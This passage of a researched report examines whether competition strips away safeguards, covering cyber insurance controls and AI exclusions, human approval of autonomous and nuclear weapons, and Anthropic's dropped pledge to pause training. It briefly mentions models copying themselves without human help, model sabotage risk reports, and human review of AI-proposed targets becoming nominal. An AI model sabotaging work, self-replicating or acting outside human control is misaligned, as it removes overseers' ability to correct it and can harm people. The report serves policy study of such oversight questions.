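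The most detailed evidence on the other controls comes from *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, which draws on questionnaires that firms filled in about their own security. Marsh McLennan (2023) announced that firms that automatically applied secure settings to their servers and other systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than firms that did not. Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report* points out that this practice did much better than the three controls insurers had most often required, one of which was multi-factor authentication. Insurers had therefore probably been asking for useful controls but leaving out the most useful one.

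These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of each control, since a firm careful enough to have one is likely to be careful in other ways. How well a firm uses a control also matters. A later Marsh study, summarised in Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan research finds cyber incident response planning reduces breach likelihood*, linked multi-factor authentication that resists phishing (tricking people into handing over their logins) to a 9 per cent lower chance of a breach than ordinary multi-factor authentication.

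Cyber insurance claims fell between 2022 and 2024, according to a Databarracks survey reported in ITPro's *Cyber insurance claims are declining* (2024). The share of organisations making a claim fell from 58 to 36 per cent, and claims of more than £1 million fell from 48 to 16 per cent of the total. Twice as many victims recovered from backups as paid a ransom, whereas most had paid in earlier years. Databarracks sells backup services, and its survey does not separate the effect of insurers' requirements from that of firms' own fear of ransomware. Still, an effective backup requirement would be expected to lead to more recoveries from backups, as the survey found.

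The company also suspects that insurance made ransomware worse at first, because policies that covered ransoms encouraged victims to pay, which financed more attacks. Some of that harm fell on uninsured firms. A backup requirement also helps those firms, because attackers earn less when fewer victims have to pay.

Cyber insurers check their customers much less closely than the factory mutuals did. They often rely on the customer's answers to a form and verify them only after a loss. The insurer of Hamilton, Canada, refused to cover the city's $18.3 million recovery bill because the city had not finished introducing multi-factor authentication, according to Prelude Security's *Why Cyber Insurance Claims Get Rejected*. Such a refusal may frighten other customers into checking their systems, but quarterly inspections could have found Hamilton's gap in time to fix it.

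Firms can also go without insurance. A subsidiary of the American health company UnitedHealth had no cyber insurance, did not require multi-factor authentication and lacked a robust backup strategy. When hackers got in, the parent company had to pay at least $872 million, Urgent Communications' *Cyber Insurance* reports. An insurer would probably have asked about both safeguards before it sold a policy.

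### When insurers compete by asking for less

An insurer can win customers by relaxing its requirements. In the factory example, an insurer that stops requiring the safeguard should raise the premium by 80,000. If it adds only 20,000, the owner can save 30,000 by dropping the safeguard, which costs 50,000, while the insurer loses 60,000 a year on average. Like the firms in the selection model, the insurer should soon notice its mistake if fires strike its customers one at a time, but it may not notice for decades if one event would hit them all.

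In the nineteenth century, competition removed one of American fire insurers' own safeguards, the reserves they needed for a bad year. The economic historian Baranoff explains that competition forced them to base premiums on short-term costs, which left too little for the fires that destroyed whole city districts once or twice in a generation. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 insurers doing business there, and policyholders received only about 40 per cent of what the companies owed them.

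Insurers restored the safeguard by competing less. In the 1880s insurance agents in many cities formed boards that fixed minimum prices and shut out agents who undercut them. The boards also inspected buildings, and some charged more for a missing fire door and less for an improvement. Customers resented the higher prices, and by 1906 nineteen states had outlawed the practice, though insurers got round the laws by having private bureaus publish "advisory" rates. After the San Francisco earthquake and fire that year, insurers paid around 90 per cent of what they owed. This history supports part of the argument that competition removes safeguards, because a binding agreement among rivals kept one that none of them had been able to keep alone. However, the agreement was made by private companies, and several governments tried to stop it.

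Prices for cyber insurance rose steeply in 2021 and began to fall in 2023 as insurers competed for customers. Relaxed requirements would be harder to see than lower prices, because an insurer can keep asking about backups but accept weaker answers. Insurers seem to have kept the basic requirements. Competition may be fairly unlikely to remove the backup requirement, because frequent ransomware attacks remind insurers of the value of backups. It is more likely to remove protection against a failure that strikes thousands of firms at once, such as a faulty update to software they all use.

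### AI exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI and so covered losses from it by default, which insurers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard American policy forms introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force, and that no state-approved insurance product replaced the lost cover.

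*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies by November. But most insurers had not addressed AI by September, and some British ones are writing it explicitly into their cover, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

According to Lyons, AI risks are hard to price because there is little history of losses and one error can repeat thousands of times. A badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line can pass a whole run of defective products before a person notices, and each defective product may lead to a claim.

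Electric light was a new hazard too, but the factory mutuals insured it. When it reached the mills around 1880, it caused frequent small fires in the first year, and Atkinson's experts wrote wiring rules in response. Twenty years later he had still not seen a considerable loss from electricity. The small fires gave insurers the information they needed before a large one occurred. Insurers may also need pressure to act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes their past investment in safety standards to a profitability crisis and public pressure over premiums. The San Francisco fire wiped out all the profit that American fire insurers had made from underwriting since 1860. AI has not yet caused insurers comparable losses.

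An exclusion of this kind depends on whether AI caused the harm, so a firm gets no discount for keeping people able to do the work by hand. But the exclusion also leaves the loss with the firm, which can give it a strong reason to be careful. The early factory mutuals refused to insure the rooms where machines tore raw cotton apart, because those rooms caught fire so often. Owners protected them much more heavily than the rest of the mill, and Atkinson calculated that they lost a smaller share of their value to fire. An exclusion encourages this care only if the owner knows about it and has enough to lose. A firm worth 1 million cannot lose 10 million, so the safeguard in the factory example would save it an average of only 8,000 a year. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that many companies don't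 know they have lost their cover for AI.

Some newer policies follow the older model of standards and inspections. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a written standard and an audit. Kenneally's company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks. She says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Her business benefits from this finding, but it is plausible, since a second password check does not prevent wrong answers from a system the firm itself installed.

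There is little sign so far that insurers make cover depend on a human fallback. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found no clear standard for AI cover of any kind. An insurer can audit an AI agent to learn how often it makes mistakes, but to learn whether the customer's staff could manage without the agent, the insurer would have to ask the customer to switch it off for a day. Few customers would welcome that test, and a competing insurer could offer cover without it.

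### Losses that insurers cannot price or pool

An insurer also needs access to whatever creates the risk. A mill owner could let an inspector into every room, but a firm that rents an AI model usually cannot let anyone examine it, and the supplier may change the model between inspections.

An insurer also doesn't reward a safeguard for preventing harm that its customer would never have to pay for. If a water utility owes households nothing when its pumps stop, its liability insurer saves no money when the utility keeps hand valves. The law can change this by making the customer liable. Moore envied a French rule that made owners pay for damage when a fire spread from their premises to a neighbour's, and insurers covered that liability for a very small premium. In 1908 fires cost $3.02 per person in the United States and an average of 33 cents in France and five other European countries. Moore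 thought the main reason for the difference was that Europeans built in stone and brick, so the figures are weak evidence of the rule's effect. Liability proposals in US bills on frontier AI would similarly make AI developers and their insurers pay for more of the harm that AI causes.

Losses are hardest to insure when they strike everyone at once. If a thousand factories burn independently, an insurer collects 100 million a year and pays out about 100 million. If a single event instead destroys all thousand once a century on average, the average loss is the same, but the insurer may owe 10 billion in its first year, a hundred years of premiums. Whitney concluded that insurance alone could not deal with city-scale fires and needed investors willing to risk their own capital.

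Safeguards can fail at that scale too. Atkinson thought mutual insurance unsafe in crowded city districts, where an owner had no control over a dangerous neighbour. In 1914 a fire destroyed about a third of Salem, Massachusetts, and the mills of the Naumkeag Steam Cotton Company, according to Smith's report to members of the factory mutuals, *Salem Conflagration and Destruction of the Mills of Naumkeag Steam Cotton Co*.

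Fire insurers spread their risks by selling policies in many cities, because a fire in Chicago does not damage buildings in Boston. Selling in many cities does not spread the risk of a fault in an AI model, which can affect customers in both cities on the same day. A firm whose staff could take over by hand would lose less in such a failure, so this kind of fallback would be particularly valuable to an insurer that covered AI failures. An insurer that excludes them has no reason to pay for fallbacks.

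## Human approval in weapon systems under military rivalry

Most insurance policies exclude war, so no insurer offers an army a discount for keeping people in control of its weapons. Human control takes time and staff and makes the weapons depend on a radio link, and the army bears the whole burden. Jamming gave South Korea a reason to expand its Loran network, a backup for satellite navigation, but because jamming can also cut the radio link, it gives armies a reason to let weapons attack without their operators.

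### Who decides to attack

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes three arrangements distinguished by Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons. With a human "in the loop", a person chooses a target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon can attack only those. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can choose and attack targets by itself, but an operator watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes once the weapon is active.

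The same weapon can operate under different degrees of human control. A person normally has direct control of the Phalanx, a gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. If more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

Sometimes a weapon has a person in the loop only because its makers and users want one there. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission alone. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision to attack. Human approval is an inefficiency kept on purpose in a drone like this, but a necessity in one that can't yet tell a tank from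 a tractor.

### What an army loses by waiting

A ship that responds too slowly to an attack can sink within two minutes, whereas a slow firm loses customers over several years. Suppose missiles flying at 300 metres a second come into view 30 kilometres from a ship, which leaves 100 seconds before they hit. An operator who needs 15 seconds to check and approve each shot can deal with six of them. None get through if three arrive, but four do if ten arrive. The pressure to drop approval therefore depends heavily on how many weapons the enemy can send at once, and cheap drones have increased that number.

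Human approval also requires a working connection to the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that most drones, ground robots and unmanned boats need a constant link to an operator to navigate, find targets and fire. Jamming, hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut that link, leaving most of these machines useless. A side whose drones can complete an attack without an operator can jam all signals in the area and keep attacking.

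People are also scarce. According to CSIS, it typically takes three to six people to hit a target with one first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. An army with 3,000 trained people could therefore run 500 to 1,000 such strikes at a time. If each person could supervise ten drones, they could run 30,000 drones at a time.

CSIS adds that an army learns how to use autonomous weapons by using them, so a rival that starts early keeps improving while a more cautious army is still deciding. If the cautious army waits for proof that requiring human approval puts it at too great a disadvantage, it may lose a battle before it changes its policy.

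### The war in Ukraine

If military rivalry removes human approval from weapon systems, it would probably do so first in Ukraine, where both armies jam each other's drones and have strong reasons to copy whatever works. CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 long-range Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles.

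Those figures measure how far machines have replaced crewed aircraft and artillery, but they give little indication of who decides to attack. In the typical drone strike that CSIS describes, a commander still makes that decision. After more than four years of full-scale war, human approval was still normal in both armies.

The main exception may be Russia's V2U drone, which Russia deployed in February 2025, according to Just Security. Ukrainian intelligence has called it autonomous. It can work where jamming blocks radio control, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. CSIS first states that nobody has fielded a drone with full autonomy from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest, but later warns that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

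Both armies may be keeping human approval only because the software is not yet good enough to replace the person, so their keeping it does not show that approval is a small disadvantage in battle. Horowitz expects autonomy to work best in "cleaner" surroundings, where a ship or a plane is easy to recognise, and worst for telling whether an individual person is a combatant. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, fits this pattern, since a radar can be detected by its transmissions. Autonomy is much harder in Ukraine's trenches and villages.

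An army can get around some jamming without giving up human approval if a person selects the target before the signal is lost. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course and complete the attack if the signal failed. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could similarly pursue a target that an operator had already selected.

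This works only if the target is known in advance. An army that sends a drone behind enemy lines to look for targets has to let the drone choose them or accept that jamming will defeat it. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones hunting convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

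### Reasons for an army to keep control

A commander needs to know what a weapon will do when his own troops are nearby. Horowitz, who supports greater use of autonomy, thinks careful review before deployment makes troops more willing to use autonomous weapons. Even a very fast weapon adds little to an army's strength if officers don't trust it enough to use it.

An enemy can also exploit predictable software. If a weapon attacks anything that transmits like a radar, the enemy can put a cheap transmitter next to a hospital. In a June letter to the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries have a reason to cause accidents by manipulating weapons the Pentagon has fielded too hastily, because an accident could lead an ally to withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. The lack of a check can therefore encourage an attack, as the lack of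 manual controls can in a power grid.

Software errors can spread faster than human errors. A thousand drones with the same software may all mistake neutral ships for enemies in the same hour, where a single pilot would make that mistake once. If the other side's weapons also respond automatically, the fighting could escalate before either government knows why it started. This is still a forecast, but Horowitz describes the Phalanx as having worked safely for decades, including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

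These arguments are a good reason to test weapons thoroughly and to limit where and for how long they can operate, but a weaker reason to have a person approve every shot. A well-tested missile used against bombers over open sea may need no further approval. And approving each shot won't make a badly tested drone safe if the operator sees only the data the drone provides.

### What American policy requires

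Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires designers to make sure that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require anyone to approve each attack, and Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, explains that its drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop". The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in January 2023 without changing its core, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

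He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile fired where communications don't work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then searches for a target without anyone being able to call off the attack. This satisfies the directive because accountable people exercised their judgment before the launch.

The directive does not prohibit any type of weapon, but it adds delay because senior officials must review some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. Among other things, they check that the weapons work as intended and that troops can use them lawfully. Non-lethal weapons and those that defend bases and ships are exempt from these reviews. Horowitz thinks that the process is not unduly burdensome, but that the mistaken belief that the directive contains a ban has slowed the armed services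 down.

Officials still describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official claimed that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This may be largely true of American practice, since no public report shows the United States deploying a fully autonomous weapon for attack. But no rule requires the practice, so it could end without a rule change.

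The directive is also only Pentagon policy, which a defence secretary can change. Congress requires the secretary to report any change to its defence committees within 30 days, and to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the United States approves and deploys. The defence act for 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. These laws make it harder to loosen the policy unnoticed, but none requires human approval.

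### The dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring AI suppliers to let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use", as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon already used widely, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

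In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but argued that current AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He offered to help improve their reliability, but according to him the Pentagon declined. The disagreement was mostly about future weapons, because the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

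On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk. DW reported that the Pentagon later signed agreements with other AI companies and left Anthropic out. The Pentagon wanted the safeguard removed, so the customer's premium w in the selection model was negative.

But the next day OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which bans using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026) says it is unclear why the Pentagon accepted that limit from OpenAI and not from Anthropic. If any such limit were a serious military handicap, the Pentagon would presumably have refused it from both companies.

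The courts have disagreed about the government's motives. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled one of the two designations unlawful. She found that the government had punished a critic, and that the Pentagon's continued interest in working with Anthropic did not suggest a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing some national security tasks, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

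If Judge Lin is right, the dispute is better evidence about politics than about competition between armies. If the appeals court is right, the Pentagon was worried about depending on a supplier that could withhold part of its product in wartime. That worry is sensible, and it is similar to the reason for keeping a manual fallback. Neither ruling settled whether a person should approve attacks.

### The order to rewrite the directive

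The clearest appeal to rivalry is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. It says that "undue bureaucracy" had slowed the adoption of AI while competitors deployed autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that.

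The memorandum does not order the Pentagon to remove human judgment. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and commanders remain accountable for lawful use. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that American forces depend on. A new directive could meet these requirements and be either looser or stricter than the old one.

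DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego doubted 90 days was long enough to work out how changes might endanger American troops. He said the existing procedures keep weapons within a set area, ensure that operators can stop them and protect them against manipulation.

The deadline was 3 September. In early December, it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had met it or what a new version would change. Congress must be informed, but the notice need not be public.

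The Pentagon has been much more open about buying autonomous weapons. Its autonomous warfare group began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the request for 2027 was about $54 billion. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September Hegseth announced a military command for autonomous warfare, which is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. The spending shows how seriously the Pentagon takes the competition, but it could buy all of these weapons and still require a person to approve each target.

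Some members of Congress want the law to require human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee, including its Republican majority, approved a draft defence bill under which these weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or shut them down, and a fail-safe that allows manual control. The Pentagon would have to record how weapons select targets, keep a register of failures and near misses, and study whether AI erodes soldiers' skills. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

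The Senate rules could be stricter than the directive. The missile Horowitz describes cannot take orders after launch, so it might fail a requirement that people be able to intervene. Enforcement would partly depend on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration wanted to cut by two thirds. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate rules would become law.

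The House committee would extend the present directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change". CSIS, which is eager for more autonomy, also wants the directive to cover software that chooses targets and tells weapons what to strike. Otherwise an army could keep a person in charge of every drone while software decides what the drones strike.

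### Approval that survives on paper

An army can stop requiring human approval, or it can keep the requirement but give people so many targets that they hardly look at each one. Changing the rule leaves a document that opponents can quote, but overloading the reviewers leaves almost no trace, because the record still shows that an officer approved each target.

The war in Iran is the most worrying recent example. Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours, which could have left little time for people to check each one. Fifty people who each spent 12 hours checking would have had 36 minutes per attack, and five people would have had less than four. However, it is not public how many people checked the attacks, and planners may have prepared many of the targets months earlier.

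Early in the same war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its data listed as a military site, reportedly because the information was out of date. A reviewer with an hour to check the target might have noticed the error with a recent photograph, but probably not with the same old data. More time to approve a strike helps only if reviewers also have an independent way to check the software's output.

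So far, the evidence is stronger for pressure on people's time than for a formal change in the rules. American policy never required approval for each conventional attack, so competition had no such rule to remove. The formal changes in 2026 removed suppliers' restrictions and ordered a rewrite whose contents are unknown. Software can now propose more targets, and people's attention fades with repeated approvals. But it is impossible to say how much American approval has become nominal without figures on how long officers spend on each target or how often they refuse one. The records the Senate committee wants could help if they include those figures.

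### Nuclear launch

Governments have been much firmer about human control of nuclear weapons, even though a surprise attack with them would do the most damage. In 2022 the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. A defence act passed in December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out such a decision. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not provide for inspections or penalties.

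Competition puts less pressure on human approval of nuclear launches because a nuclear power gains little by deciding a few seconds sooner (in Dafoe's terms, the slope is fairly flat). It makes the decision once, while an army with drones may make thousands a day. If some of a country's nuclear missiles are in submarines that an enemy cannot find, it can also wait out an attack and still strike back. A mistaken launch could also destroy the country that made it.

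The Soviet Union had more reason to worry about time, because it feared that an American strike could kill its leaders before they gave an order. It responded by building Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Once the leadership had activated the system in a crisis, it would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether the military command could still communicate. If it detected explosions and the command could no longer communicate, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets that would broadcast the launch order to the remaining missiles.

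Perimeter was semi-automatic because those officers still had to act. Its automation could also make a hasty decision less likely by giving leaders who trusted it time to see whether a warning was real. The officers were probably a weaker check than they sound, though, because they would have been cut off from their superiors, with orders to follow the procedure and little information beyond what the system gave them.

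Human approval of American nuclear launches could become nominal in a similar way. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit using AI to decide on a launch, but it leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. A president could then have a few minutes to decide alone whether to launch, working from a list of targets that software had drawn up.

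## AI developers' promises to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the training of stronger models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind what the models could do (Anthropic, 2023). No other developer had published such a policy. A developer that paused could lose sales, researchers and perhaps its place among the leaders, and Anthropic accepted that risk before any rival had. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, largely because it expected its rivals to carry on if it paused.

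### How the pause would have worked

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the rules of biology laboratories, which are stricter for more dangerous germs. It put its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Those safeguards included security that criminal hackers would be unlikely to break, and tests in which experts tried hard to get dangerous help from the model.

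Anthropic promised to test a model each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold, and at least every three months. If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop training until they were, unless a closer look showed that the test had been too sensitive. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. In its announcement, Anthropic argued that the threat of a pause gave it a direct incentive to solve the safety problems, since solving them would let it resume training.

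Anthropic's promise to pause made almost no exception for the behaviour of rivals. The company wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. It allowed an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and its board could amend the policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's proposals, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the most notable aspect of a policy it was "unilaterally adopting".

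In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception by reserving the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) puts this exception in a footnote, while the main text still requires a pause in training if security is not ready. The promise to pause therefore already depended on what rivals did, though a casual reader would have missed this.

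### What the company removed and what it kept

The table compares that version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training | No general duty to pause |
| ASL-3 protections already in use | Required | Kept |
| Security against hackers working for states | Expected requirement for more dangerous models | Recommendation for the whole industry |
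| Published reports | Summaries when a model comes out | Full risk reports every three to six months, covering some internal models |
| Future safety work | Requirements for the next levels, mostly undefined | Public roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the industry. For models that could help expert teams make biological weapons far worse than Covid-19, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against the most likely routes to such a weapon. It recommends that every developer go further and show that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to get round the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic thinks this stricter standard would keep the risk low, but it has declined to promise to meet it alone.

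Some of the additions are demanding. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks other developers already impose, it must compare its safeguards with theirs in the risk report, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must both approve. Anthropic kept an officer responsible for the policy, a channel for anonymous complaints and a yearly outside check on procedure.

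Anthropic also dropped a promise that received less attention than the pause. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the company no longer promises this. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but admitted that it was becoming harder to be sure. It published a report on the model's risk of sabotage anyway, so it had not stopped doing this work, though the new policy leaves it freer to stop.

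### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.0 describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay development until it has matched their safeguards. If one competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development.

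The appendix does not cover the case that the competitive argument concerns, in which several developers are about equally advanced and at least one is careless. Anthropic has promised to delay only where a delay would put it at little disadvantage, either because it is far ahead or because its rivals bear the same burden.

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the same three situations and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in others. The Trust can now demand an outside review of a risk report, which strengthens the policy. But Anthropic now has to show the unredacted reports to a minimum of only about 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

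Two of the three promises depend on the definition of "highly capable", which has also changed. In version 3.0 it meant a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Anthropic has since clarified that the overall pace of progress has to speed up. For example, if progress would have slowed by half without a model's research, and the model kept it level, its contribution would be enormous. But it would not count as highly capable unless it could also replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

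OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's exception requires an actual release, whereas Anthropic's old footnote could apply when a rival was on track to pass a threshold. Under clauses like these, one careless release could lead several companies to loosen their safeguards without breaking their own policies.

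### Whether competition was the reason

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*.

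Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests had given much less clear results than it had expected. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models' biological knowledge was harmless, although it could not show that this knowledge was dangerous either. It also said that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that the security needed at the highest levels might be impossible for one company. It cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

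Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, mainly emphasizes flaws in the old design. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes enormous pressure to declare that models were below the next thresholds, since crossing one could have forced a ruinous pause. He also thinks the policy drew effort towards preventing model theft and away from duller kinds of security that may have mattered more.

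Imagining Anthropic without rivals helps separate these reasons. An unclear test would be a reason to wait for a clearer one, because the company would lose income but nobody would take its place. Unclear tests are therefore a better explanation for rewriting its thresholds than for dropping its promise to pause. The lack of regulation matters mostly because it leaves rivals free to continue. Karnofsky himself accepts that slowing down might be right if Anthropic could be sure that the rest of the industry would behave similarly, which he considers implausible. The pressure to declare models safe is different, because a monopolist that stood to lose a year's sales would feel it too.

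Competition was probably the decisive reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the company was responding to competition it expected. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It had not paused and then been overtaken by a careless rival. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, rivals slow down when one firm convinces them that it will slow down, but no firm has tried this.

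A company that only wanted to protect its income could give the same explanation. A week before the change, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei had admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits. The dispute with the Pentagon is a less likely cause. It was reported in the same week as the change, but Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year.

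Some earlier changes had little to do with rivals. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because rushing made them worse. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that the ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Its reasons were technical and may well be sound, but the changes show how easily a company can adjust a standard it sets for itself.

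### Whether it had been a commitment

Critics argue that a promise was never a commitment if a company drops it when it becomes burdensome. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collects their objections in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argued that people rely on commitments precisely for when conditions are unfavourable, and that Anthropic had used this one to recruit staff and dismiss critics.

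Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy always allowed for amendment and that the company followed its own procedure. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* summarises TIME's report that Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. Karnofsky says binding promises about a fast-changing technology are hard to get right, and he regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression that Anthropic would pause unilaterally. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new version, concedes that he and his colleagues showed poor judgement in making the old one sound much more ironclad than it was.

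The critics have a strong case about the 2023 text, in which Anthropic used the word "commit" and ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were dangerous. Their case is weaker for the 2025 text, with its footnote. Most of them do not want Anthropic to pause just because it once said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to drop it but should still answer for having made the promise.

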